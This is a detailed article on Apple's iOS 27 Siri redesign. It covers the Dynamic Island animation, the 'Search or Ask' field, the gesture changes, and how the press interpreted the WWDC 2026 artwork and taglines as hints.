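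A small panel is enough for a match schedule, which is short and may be all the user wants. A party menu takes several rounds of questions and would be hard to read in a strip at the top of the screen. Siri shows the longer version only when the user pulls down, so it doesn't get in the way of someone who just wants to know when a match starts. The same gesture works in the Camera app's new Siri mode, where a user can photograph something, read a brief answer and pull down for details.

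Apple chose the questions and prepared the demonstration, so the demonstration is poor evidence of how long people watch the animation or how often the short answer is the right one. One reader of the MacRumors guide asked Siri and Google's Gemini the same questions and thought the two equally good. The reader liked that Siri answered without the flattery and padding of other chatbots. This is only one person's test, but brevity is useful in a panel this size.

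### How the design changed between the reports and the release

Gurman's April report covered only the start of this sequence. Bloomberg's March story had already described most of the later steps. Cult of Mac's *What the new, AI-powered Siri will look like* quotes the story's description of a pill labelled "Searching" with a glowing icon beside it, and a larger translucent results panel that users could pull down to begin a conversation.

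On 12 May, MacRumors (2026) relayed another Bloomberg report that described much the same steps. The results now appeared in a transparent card. Swiping on it opened a conversation that looked like an iMessage chat, with small cards for notes, weather and appointments.

The illustrations Bloomberg published on 28 May were its own drawings of the software, not screenshots, although some headlines blurred this by calling them "leaked". In the comments on MacRumors' *iOS 27's Siri App and 'Search or Ask' Feature* (2026), one reader hoped the real thing would look better because "this doesn't look like anything Apple would make". The drawings are useful for the order of the steps and the position of the main elements, but much less useful for the visual finish.

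The table compares these reports with iOS 27. The most detailed accounts of the finished sequence come from the summer's test versions, so Apple may have changed small details before September.

| Step | Bloomberg, March and April | Illustrations and report, 28 May | iOS 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User calls Siri by voice or button | Island expands with "Search or Ask"; April adds a glowing cursor and thin outline | A new Siri animation in the Island | A swirling, glowing pill grows out of the Island |
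| Siri works on the request | March: a pill labelled "Searching" and a glowing icon | Bloomberg had reported a glowing "searching" label days earlier | An animation and a status indicator |
| Siri answers | March: a translucent panel | A rich text card that pops out of the Island | The pill expands into a short response, sometimes with an app-style card |
| User pulls down | March: a back-and-forth conversation | A conversation inside the Siri app | A larger view with a text bar and a "+" button |
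| User wants a different AI service | Not part of the described sequence | A drop-down menu in the Island | Extensions can send some questions to other chatbots |

The first row contains the clearest error in the April report, or at least in Gurman's phrasing. He wrote that the prompt appeared "when Siri is triggered", which suggests that someone who said "Hey Siri" would see it too. By 28 May, Bloomberg was describing two separate features. In the passages quoted in 9to5Mac's *iOS 27 leak reveals new Siri design, Camera app, more*, speaking or holding the button starts the animation, while swiping from the top of the screen opens "Search or Ask". Apple released that version. Apple may have changed the design between the two reports, or Gurman may have compressed two features into one sentence for a newsletter. The second explanation seems a little more likely because the March story also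 combined them.

Bloomberg's May report also differs from the finished software on where the conversation opens. It placed the conversation inside the Siri app, which would take users away from what they were doing. Titi described a new "conversational experience" without mentioning a change of app, and iPhone Life tells readers to expand the Siri window. Both descriptions fit a panel that grows in place, with the conversation available in the app later. The March wording, in which users pull the panel down further, was closer to this.

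What happened to the "Searching" label is less clear. Das Gupta mentions a status indicator and MacRumors mentions an animation, but neither gives any wording. The translucent panel probably survived in some form, since MacRumors' *Hands-On With iOS 27's Siri AI* (2026) describes a "glassy" bubble with responses in the same area.

The drop-down menu is the most visible feature of the May illustrations missing from later descriptions of the Island. It offered Ask, Siri and ChatGPT, according to a Verge article reposted by techyes. Apple did announce a way to use other chatbots. Das Gupta explains that users can install compatible apps as Extensions and send them certain questions, though only Siri can control settings or act inside other apps. But neither Das Gupta nor the MacRumors guide describes a menu for this in the pill. Apple may have moved the choice elsewhere, or reviewers may not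 have thought it worth mentioning.

### Phones without an Island

Some iPhones with a Dynamic Island cannot run Siri AI, as MacRumors had expected on the day of the April report. The iPhone 14 Pro models and the standard iPhone 15 and 15 Plus still show calls and timers in the Island, but they do not have the new Siri.

The iPhone 16e and 17e run Siri AI but have the older notch, a black area attached to the top edge of the screen that software does not expand. In another Beebom article, *iOS 27 Added One Gesture to the Dynamic Island*, Jain reports that swiping down from the top centre did not open Siri on either phone. Jain was using the first developer beta and thought Apple might extend the gesture to these phones later. In late August, Engadget's *How to use the new Siri app in iOS 27* still described the gesture as a swipe down from the Dynamic Island.

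People whose iPhones have no Dynamic Island lose a shortcut to Siri, but they can still speak to it or hold the side button. iPhone Life also describes a way to type questions without using the Island, which starts with a swipe down the middle of the Home Screen. Siri's appearance on these phones when it answers is less well documented. Apple uses a circular orb on the iPad, which also has no Island, so something similar would make sense on a notched iPhone.

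### When the Island is already in use

A user may well have a timer running when they call Siri. According to Apple's 2024 design guidelines, when two Live Activities share the Dynamic Island, one stays attached to it and the other shrinks to a small circle or oval beside it. Touching and holding either one expands it. On phones without a Dynamic Island, an important update appears briefly as a banner at the top of the screen.

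These rules predate the new Siri and do not cover it. Siri would most naturally take over the space while the user is talking to it and then release it, because a short interruption does not affect a timer and Siri's pill is much too large to sit beside the hardware as a small circle. A user following a football score or a taxi on the Island would briefly lose sight of it. The edge light could have avoided this by leaving that area clear.

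### The iPhone 18 Pro and the iPhone Duo

Siri was a pill in the Dynamic Island but a circle almost everywhere else, which led several Apple news sites to speculate in June about the next iPhones. Cult of Mac's *iPhone 18 Pro’s smaller Dynamic Island* said that the cutout forced Siri to stretch "wide and flat" and that the result looked out of place. MacRumors credited an X user, Michal Langmajer, with suggesting that Siri might become a true circle on the next phones, which were rumoured to have a narrower Island. Christoffel went further and wrote that Siri's shape seemed to confirm the narrower Island.

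The geometry supports at least part of this. MacRumors repeated a leaker's claim that the cutout is about 20.7 mm wide on the iPhone 17 Pro and 13.5 mm wide on its successor. A circle wide enough to hide the older cutout would reach more than 2 cm down the screen, while one for the narrower cutout would cover about 43 percent as much area. A pill was therefore the sensible shape for the phones that existed in June, whether or not Apple had a circle in mind for later ones.

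On 9 September, Apple (2026) announced the iPhone 18 Pro and 18 Pro Max with a smaller Island that can show three Live Activities at once. The hardware rumour was right, but Apple presented the change as room for more information and did not mention Siri's shape, so the announcement does not confirm the circle. Christoffel's inference was also weaker than its correct result suggests, because Apple would have needed a pill in iOS 27 for existing phones even if the new phones had kept the old cutout.

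PhoneArena reported that the Island on the iPhone Duo, Apple's first folding phone, sits vertically at the side of both displays, which leaves more height for content. A panel that drops from the top centre does not fit that layout well, so Apple presumably had to adapt the sequence.

### What reviewers thought of it

Jain was the most enthusiastic reviewer. After a week with the beta on an iPhone Air, Jain, who had left iPhone for Android because of iOS 26, was considering switching back. Jain mostly praised being able to reach Siri and search from inside any app. While a song was playing, Jain asked when it came out, without naming it, and Siri gave the date. Siri also picked out emails from Beebom in an open Gmail inbox and identified actors in a Spider-Man trailer. The Island made these questions convenient to ask, but the answers depended on Siri's new ability to understand the screen,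 which would have been just as useful if Siri appeared as an edge light instead.

Engadget's reviewer called the Dynamic Island swipe "a tidy piece of UI design" but found it "a bit cramped", because swiping from the top left already opens notifications and swiping from the top right opens Control Center, the panel of quick settings. All three gestures start from an edge a few centimetres wide, and the reviewer hoped that habit would eventually help. Calling Siri by voice or with the side button avoids the problem.

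In a comment that got ten votes on MacRumors' June article about the pill, one reader said they hardly noticed the Island any more because it "blends in". Most people would want a screen cutout to blend in, but this makes the Island a less obvious place to look for an assistant.

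## The "Search or Ask" prompt

The "Search or Ask" prompt refers to two tasks that used to be separate on the iPhone. People searched with Spotlight and asked Siri questions, usually out loud. In iOS 27, they can do both from one text field.

Apple had also tied Spotlight to particular screens. The iOS 16 edition of Apple's *iPhone User Guide* lists the feature as "Search from the Home Screen or Lock Screen", so someone in the middle of a video had to leave it to look for a file. MacStories' *Siri AI and Apple's Trickle-Up Strategy*, published in July, says its reviewer had wanted Spotlight inside other apps for years. Jain had the same complaint and noted that Mac users could already use a keyboard shortcut to open it over anything on screen.

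Apple's June press release described the new swipe as a way to start a conversation, so it is easy to miss that the swipe also opens search. In the keynote, Titi told iPhone users they could swipe down "to search or to start a conversation with Siri by typing", according to WWDC Index. In May, Bloomberg, as quoted by 9to5Mac, had compared the field to Spotlight, but with "more advanced results and additional data from within apps".

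The "or" is slightly misleading, because users type without first choosing between searching and asking, and the software has to determine which one they want.

### A typed request

Swiping down from the Dynamic Island opens the prompt and a keyboard. The phone can offer suggestions before the user types anything. KNTS's *iOS 27 beta 5 brings new app icons* reports that the August beta added settings to show zero, four or eight suggested apps and to turn shortcuts and recent searches on or off.

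Someone watching a video can type "Calculator" into the field and tap the app in the search results. Jain used the field to look for other apps while browsing YouTube, and to do sums while using a banking app, without opening the calculator.

The prompt also takes open questions, which have no search result to tap. The MacStories reviewer was planning to drive back to Rome from Gaeta, on the Italian coast, and disliked the mountain roads that Apple Maps recommended. Without leaving Maps, the reviewer swiped down and typed a long request for a route that stayed on the motorway, even if it took longer. Siri suggested going south to join the motorway at Cassino or Capua and created a route that opened in Maps. The reviewer took the Cassino entrance and found it more comfortable.

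According to iPhone Life's instructions, which start from the Home Screen, the user sends a question by tapping a blue arrow on the keyboard or "Show Results". After expanding the answer, the user can move the conversation to the Siri app by tapping a button with outward-facing arrows.

Many entries fall somewhere between an app name and a question. When Engadget's reviewer typed "Black Clover", the title of an animated series, the phone brought up the episode the reviewer had most recently been watching on the streaming service Crunchyroll. Someone else might have wanted a plot summary or a web page. The result was a good match here, but one example can't show how often that happens.

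### How the software separates searches from questions

Apple demonstrated the sorting on the Mac, where it had built Siri into Spotlight. Titi first used Spotlight to find a folder of family documents, then typed, "How should I think about building a makerspace in a shed?" A makerspace is a shared workshop, in this case for a school's 3D printers. "As I typed, Spotlight recognized this is a query for Siri," Titi said. Pressing Return started the conversation.

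Spotlight therefore classified the entry before Titi submitted it. This lets users pick a file instead if they see that the Mac is about to send its name to Siri.

Titi didn't explain how Spotlight recognised the question. It could look for question words, count the words, check whether anything on the computer matches, use a language model, or combine several of these. The makerspace question would have been easier to recognise than "Black Clover" by any of these methods, since it begins with "How", is eleven words long and is unlikely to be a file name.

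The best evidence for the iPhone comes from reviewers. The MacStories reviewer called the search box "smart enough" to tell whether someone wants to launch an app or is writing a longer request to Siri. The reviewer was describing how the box behaved over a month of use and had no special knowledge of the method behind it. Apple may well use the same method on the iPhone and the Mac, but the Mac demonstration doesn't establish that.

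The sorting also affects questions about the wider world. A reviewer for Digital Trends found that a question needing a web search used to lead to Safari and a page of links, whereas the phone now gave a concise answer on the spot "most times". A person who wants the links, for example to compare several shops, can at least request a normal web search with the "Search the Web" option, which the fifth beta added to the results.

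### The search index and Apple's servers

Both searching and asking depend on the search index, which Apple's Stacey Ford described in the keynote as "a rich catalog your device builds of all your content". Apple rebuilt the index for iOS 27 and the matching iPad and Mac software, where it supports search in Spotlight, Photos and Mail. After the update, the device indexes everything already stored on it, then adds new items almost immediately. Ford said the new index was more stable and covered more old and new content. Mail also got a new ranking system, meant to put the right message at the top even if it is months old.

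Siri uses the same catalogue for personal context. Federighi called it a "semantic index", which generally means software can match items by meaning as well as by exact words. That could explain how Siri found Maria's message about coconut cookies when Titi asked about a dessert. Other companies' apps can add their content to the index, and Apple tells developers that Siri will credit an app when it shows that app's content.

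According to Apple, the index and the App Toolbox, which Siri uses to find actions it can take in apps, both work entirely on the device. For a question about the wider world, Apple Intelligence gets current information from the web and generates the answer on Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers. So the phone should be able to find the calculator by itself, but a question about a concert next month needs the web and a server.

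To answer a question about a user's own messages, the phone finds the relevant message in its private index. A complicated request may also need a larger model on a server, which would have to receive the relevant text, so some personal content may leave the phone. Apple says that these servers do not store personal data or make it accessible to Apple or anyone else, and that outside experts can check this.

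Two similar requests can also count differently towards the daily limit Apple is introducing with iOS 27.3. Apple's support document, quoted in MacStories' *Posts tagged with "Siri AI"*, separates "everyday" requests from "advanced" ones. Typing out a party's address and asking Siri to text it to Mark is an everyday request, which still works after the user reaches the limit. If Siri has to look up the address and work out when Mark should leave, the request is advanced and has to wait until the limit resets or the user moves to an eligible iCloud+ plan.

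In July, the index did not yet work as well as Apple had promised. Engadget reported that it could take several days to build after the update, and that Apple suggested leaving the phone plugged in longer to speed this up. Engadget's reviewer could get Siri to find delivery updates in Apple's Mail app but not in Gmail. Users can exclude apps they don't want Siri to look through.

MacStories had much worse results. Its reviewer wrote that personal context had "literally never worked". Siri could find recent texts but struggled with older ones, and it missed an email that gave the dates of the staff's time off the previous summer. ChatGPT found the dates in a minute. The reviewer had been using iOS 27 for a month, so the first few days of indexing probably don't explain the failures. But the reviewer was using test software two months before the release, and Apple promised "more relevant and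 comprehensive results" in its September release notes, reproduced by 9to5Mac.

These errors matter more in a search field that also gives answers. If a search finds nothing, the user can see that it failed and try other words. When the MacStories reviewer asked for a link saved in a note, Siri replied that the note had no links, though it did. Someone who didn't remember the link would have had no reason to keep looking.

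### What the swipe replaced

Swiping down from the top of the screen, the new gesture for "Search or Ask", had opened Notification Center, the list of recent alerts, since iOS 5 in 2011. On 5 June, three days before the keynote, Gurman reported that notifications would move to the top-left corner to make way for "Search or Ask". MacRumors' *iOS 27 Notifications Will Slide in From Left Side* (2026) added that the change might apply only to phones that could run Apple Intelligence.

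Both points proved correct. Beebom's *iOS 27 Announced with Smarter Siri AI* describes the new arrangement, in which Control Center stays at the top right. On an iPhone with a Dynamic Island, the swipes work like this:

| Where the user swipes down | Siri AI off | Siri AI on |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | Notification Center | Notification Center |
| Top centre | Notification Center | Search or Ask |
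| Top right | Control Center | Control Center |
| Middle of the Home Screen | Search | Search, with questions to Siri |

iOS 27 kept the Spotlight swipe on the Home Screen and gave it a second use. MacRumors wrote in August that the new interface "replaces the former Spotlight search option", which is true of what people see, but Apple still called its search system Spotlight in the September release notes.

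Swiping down from the top middle of the screen no longer opens Notification Center. Swiping from the top left still does, as it did before, but the middle is a wider target and easier to reach with a thumb for people who hold the phone in their right hand.

The change takes effect when the owner turns on Siri AI, as PhoneArena explained during the beta. Cult of Mac's *iOS 27 just broke your oldest iPhone habit* predicted that people probably wouldn't notice "until it's too late". Hall (2026) raised the complaint again on 1 October, after the release, in *iOS 27 breaks 15 years of muscle memory on iPhone and iPad*.

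The problem came later in Japan, where iOS 27.2 added Japanese to Siri AI and so changed the gesture for many users for the first time. On 28 October, Funaki (2026) reported growing complaints in *iOS27.2で上からスワイプするとSiri AIが出る、通知センターを開く方法* from people who had installed the update and now found notifications harder to open or started Siri by accident. On 5 December, Smith (2026) was still explaining the change to BGR's readers in *If Your iPhone's Notification Swipe Stopped Working, Here's Why*.

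None of this shows how many people start Siri by mistake, and those who adapted in a day had little reason to complain. But the same confusion appeared in the summer betas and again in Japan in October, which suggests that the new arrangement causes it rather than a bug in one version.

Funaki also suggests opening Notification Center with Back Tap, which responds to taps on the back of the phone, or AssistiveTouch, a floating button on the screen. The iOS 27 edition of Apple's *iPhone User Guide* explains how to return to the previous assistant, which Apple now calls Siri Classic. That would mean giving up the new Siri, a major drawback for someone who likes it and only wants the old swipe back.

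One reader of MacRumors' hands-on worried instead that swiping at the Island would leave finger grease on the front camera and smear every selfie. A reply mocking the complaint about touching a touchscreen got 25 votes. People had already been swiping down from that spot for years to see their notifications, so any extra grease would come only from swiping more often.

### The wording from the first beta to the release

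The prompt seems to have kept the wording that Bloomberg first reported in March. Jain, using the first beta in June, wrote that Apple "officially" called the feature "Search or Ask". In July, PhoneArena's *Apple iOS 27 Beta 3* gave the clearest account of the on-screen text, describing the Island expanding "to read" those words. MacRumors still used that name in late August.

These articles don't always use the prompt's exact name. Jain also calls the feature "Ask Siri", and MacRumors calls it "Search and Ask Siri" one sentence before calling it "Search or Ask". Neither site reports that Apple changed the prompt, so these are more likely loose descriptions than different versions of it.

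In the first two betas, the keyboard that appeared with the prompt was so pale that PhoneArena's reviewer found the letters hard to see. Apple darkened the keys in the third beta and changed the suggestion settings in the fifth. KNTS lists many other small changes in the fifth beta, including new icons and British voices, but no new wording for the prompt.

The evidence for the finished software is less direct. In its October user guide, Apple tells people with Siri AI to swipe down from the top of the screen but doesn't quote the prompt. The prompt in the released version very probably reads "Search or Ask", since the name was still in use about three weeks before the release.

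## How the press read Apple's artwork and taglines

Many people learned of Gurman's theory about the glowing "26" from other sites rather than from his newsletter. About ten outlets repeated it between 19 and 22 April. They credited Gurman or Bloomberg, but some stated the theory more strongly than he had, and a few made it look as though others had reached it independently.

### The April coverage

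MacRumors and 9to5Mac presented the link between the artwork and the Siri redesign as fact in their headlines, then credited Gurman in the first sentence. MacTrast's *WWDC 2026 Graphic Teases Revamped Siri Interface for iOS 27* (2026) did the same. Readers who saw only the headlines would not have known that the idea came from one reporter.

Apple World Today's *Apple's 2026 WWDC logo may be teasing a new look for Siri* (2026) had a more careful headline, but it credited Gurman with comparing the glow to a "light bloom effect", a phrase that isn't in the passage 9to5Mac quoted from him. AppleInsider probably coined the phrase, since its *WWDC 2026's focus will be on iOS 27's Siri overhaul* (2026) uses it and is worded very similarly to Apple World Today's article throughout. AppleInsider kept more distance from the theory than most, writing that Gurman had "seized upon" the logo.

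PhoneArena (2026) made the strongest claim. Gurman had written that the new interface "looks similar" to the lit-up digits, but PhoneArena wrote that the "26" "mirrors this exact interaction", which a still picture of two digits cannot do. It also wrote that Gurman had analyzed Apple's promotional materials and found that they revealed the new Siri, but the main details had already come from Bloomberg's sources in March.

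Apple's record doesn't support PhoneArena's argument that the company would not tease a design it did not plan to ship. The iPhone 16 advertising campaign promoted a more personal Siri that did not arrive on time, and a glow in a logo is a weaker commitment than an advertising campaign. The edge light did arrive on schedule, so Apple's visual designs may be more reliable than its promises about AI.

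*The WWDC 2026 logo could be a huge clue about the future* (Fear, 2026), an article for the design site Creative Bloq, attributes the theory about the glow to "fans" who "speculate", but the only person it names is Gurman. It also mentions a fan theory that Lil' Finder Guy, a small Apple mascot, could become the next Siri. The mascot appeared at the conference as a pin in the developers' gift bags.

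Gotechtor made a similar but more serious mistake. It credited "the internet" with the theory, then wrote that "this time, the speculation actually holds up" because Bloomberg's findings matched it. But Bloomberg's own reporter had started the theory, so those findings were not independent confirmation.

MacRumors readers were less excited. Several of the top-rated comments on its article argued about whether Apple should number its software after the following year, and another reader asked how many coats of paint Siri had by now.

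### Whether anyone made the link before 19 April

At least one reader may have seen a hint of the new Siri in the artwork. On 23 March, the day Apple published it, readers of MacRumors' *Apple Announces WWDC 2026 Will Take Place June 8 to 12* (2026) began guessing what the conference would bring. The top-rated comment correctly predicted a new Siri and a slider for Liquid Glass but did not mention the artwork. In the forum thread for the same article, another reader wondered whether the artwork suggested a "spotlight/light effect" for a new Siri animation.

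That is a good guess, but the comment is undated, so it could have been written after Bloomberg's March story or even Gurman's newsletter. The same reader also wondered whether the lack of other clues meant a quiet year of bug fixes.

Professional writers were more cautious. On 24 March, heise online's *WWDC 2026 on June 8* (2026) took the glowing circle as an allusion to Apple's headquarters and said the lettering invited speculation. It warned that Apple's imagery is so abstract that people cannot necessarily draw conclusions from it even in retrospect. The article also discussed the expected new Siri but did not connect it to the glow.

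Macworld later slightly overstated its early prediction. In May, Macworld's *Apple's WWDC 26 invitation features the tagline 'Coming Bright Up'* (2026) gave a glowing Siri in the Dynamic Island as its "best guess" about the new invitation, and said Macworld had made the same guess when Apple first announced the date and logo. But Macworld's article of 23 March predicted a new Siri without interpreting the artwork. It could not easily have guessed the glowing Island that day, because Bloomberg had not yet reported it. Macworld may have made the connection in another article soon afterwards. People can also easily remember a general expectation as a more precise one after learning what to look for.

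### The May invitation

Apple sent out invitations on 18 May for the keynote. One image showed the white rings with "WWDC26" in the middle. Another was an animated version of the Swift bird with a glowing, metallic finish. The tagline, "Coming bright up", is a pun on "coming right up".

By then the press had been reading about a glowing Siri for a month, and many outlets saw it in the invitation. Tom's Guide's *Apple WWDC 2026 keynote announced for June 8* (2026) identified the rings as Apple Park but described the glow and the tagline as hints of a new look for Siri, whereas most rumours had concerned its abilities. Bloomberg had reported the visual overhaul eight weeks earlier, so the invitation added very little to what was already known.

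Some sites treated the theory as settled. Gizchina's *Apple's Final Tim Cook Keynote Is on June 8* (2026) called the tagline "a literal preview" of an interface that Gurman had "confirmed months ago". Gurman had reported one month earlier that the design was in testing, and had warned that Apple might change it. PhoneArena's *Apple just locked in WWDC 2026 with media invites* (2026) referred readers to its April article, in which the logo now "seems to confirm" that Siri was moving.

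Others found little information in the invitation. AppleInsider's *WWDC 2026 media invites read 'Coming bright up'* (2026) called the tagline cryptic and of little use as a clue, though the site had argued in April that Apple was already marketing the new look. At The Verge, Richard Lawler acknowledged that Apple's invitations can sometimes tease what is coming, but wrote that "your guess is as good as mine", according to the copy of his post in thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Apple wwdc* (2026).

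T3's *Apple's WWDC 26 invites give us cheeky clues* (2026) argues that Apple never chooses its event imagery by accident, but notes that working out the clues "is often tricky". It suggests that the artwork might point to some kind of lighting enhancement, or simply to a brighter future for Siri and Apple Intelligence, which would be hard to disprove. Its most specific suggestion is that the circles showed where Siri would sit, on the left of the Dynamic Island, to balance the camera lens on the right. The Siri that Apple released to developers three weeks later was a pill that grew out of the whole Island.

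T3 wrote that the bird looked very much like Liquid Glass, and AppleMagazine (2026) suggested that Siri might get a similar glass-like layer, which would leave the open app visible and look different depending on whether Siri was listening, thinking or acting. This was a reasonable guess, since Siri did end up showing its answers in a glassy panel. Macworld suggested more simply that the bird's prominence might mean big news for Swift. This was a safe guess because, as the magazine noted, the conference brings large Swift updates every year.

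### "All systems glow"

On 1 June, a week before the keynote, Greg Joswiak posted a new animation and tagline, "All systems glow". AppleInsider (2026) noted that Joswiak had changed the tagline at the same point in 2025. Apple also released wallpapers with close-ups of the "glowing, liquid logo" from the animation, a playlist on Apple Music and a video for developers preparing for the week.

MacRumors' *Apple Teases Next Week's WWDC 2026 Event* (2026) said the tagline "likely hints" at the new Siri. The Verge, in a post copied in techyes.pages.dev's *Wwdc 2026 news announcements* (2026), wrote only that the logo "could match" the rumoured design. Cult of Mac's *Apple reveals 'All systems glow' tagline, wallpaper and playlist for WWDC26* (2026) allowed that the phrase might refer to "something else entirely", but concluded a paragraph later that Apple had been "telegraphing its intentions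 all along".

A few hours after Joswiak's post, X began adding a small Apple logo to posts with the #WWDC26 hashtag. *#WWDC26 hashmoji now live on X ahead of next week's keynote* (Mendes, 2026) describes the icon as metallic and reflective, with "the same chromatic aberration effect" that people widely expected in Siri's new look. Gurman's quoted descriptions mention a glow and colours but not chromatic aberration. People may have expected that effect partly because they had seen it in the artwork. In that case, the icon resembled Apple's earlier artwork and added no new evidence about Siri.

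Some people had other ideas about the glow. In *WWDC 2026 Preview* (2026), a collection of posts on Michael Tsai's blog, a commentator called Clarko joked that the tagline meant Apple was keeping Liquid Glass whether people liked it or not. In a comment with 17 votes under the MacRumors article, one person hoped for new computers with a glowing Apple logo on the lid, as older MacBooks had. A reader had asked for the same thing in April.

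All of these predictions came true. Siri glowed, and Liquid Glass stayed. On 28 October, Apple announced a high-end MacBook Pro with a touchscreen and a glowing logo on the back, MacRumors reported. If Apple had shown that laptop at the June conference, "All systems glow" would have seemed to describe it very well, and the press would probably have remembered the artwork as a clue to the MacBook.

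Three days before the keynote, Macworld's *Bright?* (2026) made the best sceptical case, arguing that Apple "likes the idea of clues more than the reality of them" because it wants to encourage speculation without giving anything useful away. Macworld still thought the answer was "probably Siri", and Bloomberg's reporting let it be confident of that whatever Apple meant by its puns.

### The record of earlier conferences

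PhoneArena and Gotechtor supported the April theory with examples of earlier Apple events. The most relevant are the developer conferences, where Apple introduces new software designs.

| Conference | Tagline and imagery | What people expected | What Apple announced | When people could make the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | "Call to code" | Nothing specific from the tagline | iOS 16 and new Macs | No clear link |
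| 2023 | "Code new worlds" | A headset, from earlier rumours | A mixed-reality headset | Beforehand, with help from the rumours |
| 2024 | "Coming in Swiftly", with a neon Swift bird | Speed and new chips; AI and Siri from rumours | Apple Intelligence and Siri's edge light | Mostly afterwards |
| 2025 | "On the horizon", then "Sleek peek", with glass-like artwork | A glass-like interface, from rumours | Liquid Glass | Beforehand, with help from the rumours |
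| 2026 | "Coming bright up", then "All systems glow", with glowing artwork | A glowing Siri, from Bloomberg's reports | Siri AI | Beforehand, with help from the reports |

Macworld called the 2022 and 2023 taglines about as uninformative as possible for a programming conference. That is a little harsh on 2023's "Code new worlds", which suits the headset Apple announced that year, a device that surrounds its wearer with virtual objects. Fortune (2025) described the headset as the main announcement of the 2023 conference and Apple's first major push into AI as the main announcement of 2024.

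The 2024 conference is the weakest of the precedents because the link between its neon bird and Siri's glowing edge is easy to see in hindsight. According to Gotechtor, Bloomberg considered the glow in that year's logo an early hint of Siri's Apple Intelligence design. But before the event, Creative Bloq's *New WWDC keynote logo suggests Apple has a need for speed* (2024) linked the tagline "Coming in Swiftly" and the diving bird to speed. Creative Bloq expected Apple to discuss bringing the M4 chip to the MacBook Pro, which Apple did not do until that October. It also predicted AI and a major change to Siri, but based those predictions on rumours.

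The 2025 conference is a much better precedent. A week before it began, MacRumors' *Apple Shares New 'Sleek Peek' Teaser Ahead of WWDC 2025 Next Week* (2025) suggested that the tagline could refer to a rumoured glass-like design. The conference graphic had changed from a glass-like rainbow to a glass-like Apple logo. One reader joked in a comment with 26 votes that they had a feeling the new interface would look like frosted glass. Apple announced Liquid Glass the following Monday.

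The image was much more informative than the words. Macworld noted that nobody could have guessed Liquid Glass from "Sleek peek" alone, and that the phrase would suit almost any product launch. The glass logo did hint at the design, but the people who recognised the hint already knew what to look for, because Gurman had reported the design and its name before the conference.

There is one good precedent for artwork that resembled a new interface, and perhaps a second from 2024. This makes Gurman's theory more believable but doesn't show that Apple does this reliably.

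### "Hi, Speed" and "Far Out"

PhoneArena's other two examples came from iPhone launches. Apple used "Hi, Speed" for the October 2020 event where it introduced its first 5G phones. AppleTrack's *A brief history of Apple event invites & Easter eggs* says the tagline "confirms" 5G. The tagline fits, but people already expected 5G, and it would have fitted a faster processor just as well.

The artwork for that event included circles. Beforehand, Creative Bloq's *Apple reveals iPhone 12 event* reported that a leaker thought the circles might show a new accessory. AppleTrack later matched the circular design to the bottom of the HomePod mini, a small round speaker. Apple also introduced a round magnetic charger that day, so the circles could match at least two products.

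Apple used the tagline "Far Out" for the launch of the iPhone 14 in September 2022. A preview reposted on welcomenews.pages.dev suggested that it might refer to a better telephoto camera or to the long-rumoured satellite connection. Apple announced emergency messaging by satellite, so the second guess was right.

Gurman claimed that the "26" showed what an interface would look like. Both slogans are puns on a feature and didn't show an interface, so Liquid Glass is the only one of PhoneArena's three precedents that supports that kind of claim.

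### Why the hits seem so impressive

People have long tried to decode Apple's invitations. Elmer-DeWitt (2013), in *Via The Verge 10 years of Apple press invitations annotated*, called this a "parlor game" for journalists and noted that Apple's messages had become more obscure over the years. In 2003 Apple announced iTunes for Windows with a line about the year's biggest music story getting bigger. Ten years later its slogan was "This should brighten everybody's day", which Elmer-DeWitt thought revealed nothing about the new iPhones. Someone pointed out only afterward that the invitation contained the shape of the iPhone 5s home button.

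That 2013 slogan also referred to brightness, but Apple announced the brightly coloured iPhone 5c that year, not a glowing assistant.

The press's wrong guesses are less memorable. Before the 2018 developer conference, pundits decided that its three-dimensional artwork meant virtual and augmented reality. techpartner.news' *Apple imagery sends pundits into a frenzy* (2018) made fun of them, since Apple had announced tools for both the year before. Apple did show improved augmented-reality tools at the event, so the guess could generously be counted as correct. That September's iPhone invitation showed a plain ring, and Inverse's *Apple Has Sent the Famous Invites for Its September 12 Product Launch* reported that some people expected a round Apple Watch. Inverse thought the ring was probably Apple's headquarters. The watch theory is harder to defend, because the new watch was rectangular.

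In 2025, Apple's event invitation looked like a thermal image, which led to more theories. Cult of Mac's *Colorful event logo might hint at new iPhone or Apple Watch features* asked whether it hinted at a way to cool the iPhone 17 Pro or a new sensor for the Apple Watch. Apple did give the phone a new cooling system. The invitation is now easy to present as a clue to that system, but only by leaving out the theory about the watch.

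AppleTrack's list leaves out any event with no known hint, so readers see a long run of matches and can't calculate how often Apple's invitations contain no hint. In 2019 the blogger Matt Birchler used a better method, comparing each of the last ten iPhone invitations with what Apple announced. He thought that year's invitation was a decent but imperfect match. The colours in its logo were broadly those of the iPhone 11 range, but the shades were different and there was no blue phone.

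A vague image can easily match an announcement by chance. Suppose Apple announces 15 things at an event, and the image has a one-in-ten chance of resembling each of them. If those chances are independent, the probability that it resembles at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79 percent. Apple also publishes several images and taglines before each conference, which gives people more chances to find a match.

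With the same numbers, someone who says before the event that the image refers to Siri has only a one-in-ten chance of being right by luck. Gurman did name Siri in advance, so that theory is much better supported than the one about the iPhone 5s button. However, Gurman knew about the design from sources before connecting it to the picture. The correct prediction therefore shows that the sources were good, but not how much anyone could have learned from the artwork without them.

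PC World made the sceptical argument in its strongest form, telling readers that an iPhone invitation "doesn't hold a single clue" and that their guesses would be wrong. A few sentences later, it conceded that people might understand the design after the event. The 2025 glass logo is a fair counterexample to the stronger claim, because people understood it beforehand, but only with the help of rumours.

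### Whether Apple confirmed the connection

Apple has made no known public statement confirming that the artwork previewed Siri. It did not explain the imagery in March or in its May announcement (Apple, 2026).

The keynote on 8 June opened with a glowing Apple logo, according to Simon's *WWDC 2026 live blog* (2026). In the part about Siri, Apple spoke only of a "brand-new design" and did not refer back to the artwork, though the keynote would have been an obvious time to reveal the joke. The announcement reprinted in MacDailyNews' *Apple introduces Siri AI, a remarkably more capable and personal assistant* (2026) focused on what Siri could do, calling it "profoundly more capable and conversational".

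On the day of the keynote, Cult of Mac's *iOS 27 debuts at WWDC26 with brighter Siri, better Visual Intelligence* (2026) reported that "some theorized" the graphic had previewed the interface, without naming Gurman. Four days later, IDC's *WWDC 2026* (2026) stated that "All systems glow" had been "a tease of exactly this", meaning the glowing Siri in the Dynamic Island. IDC had seen the finished design but gave no source for its claim about Apple's intentions.

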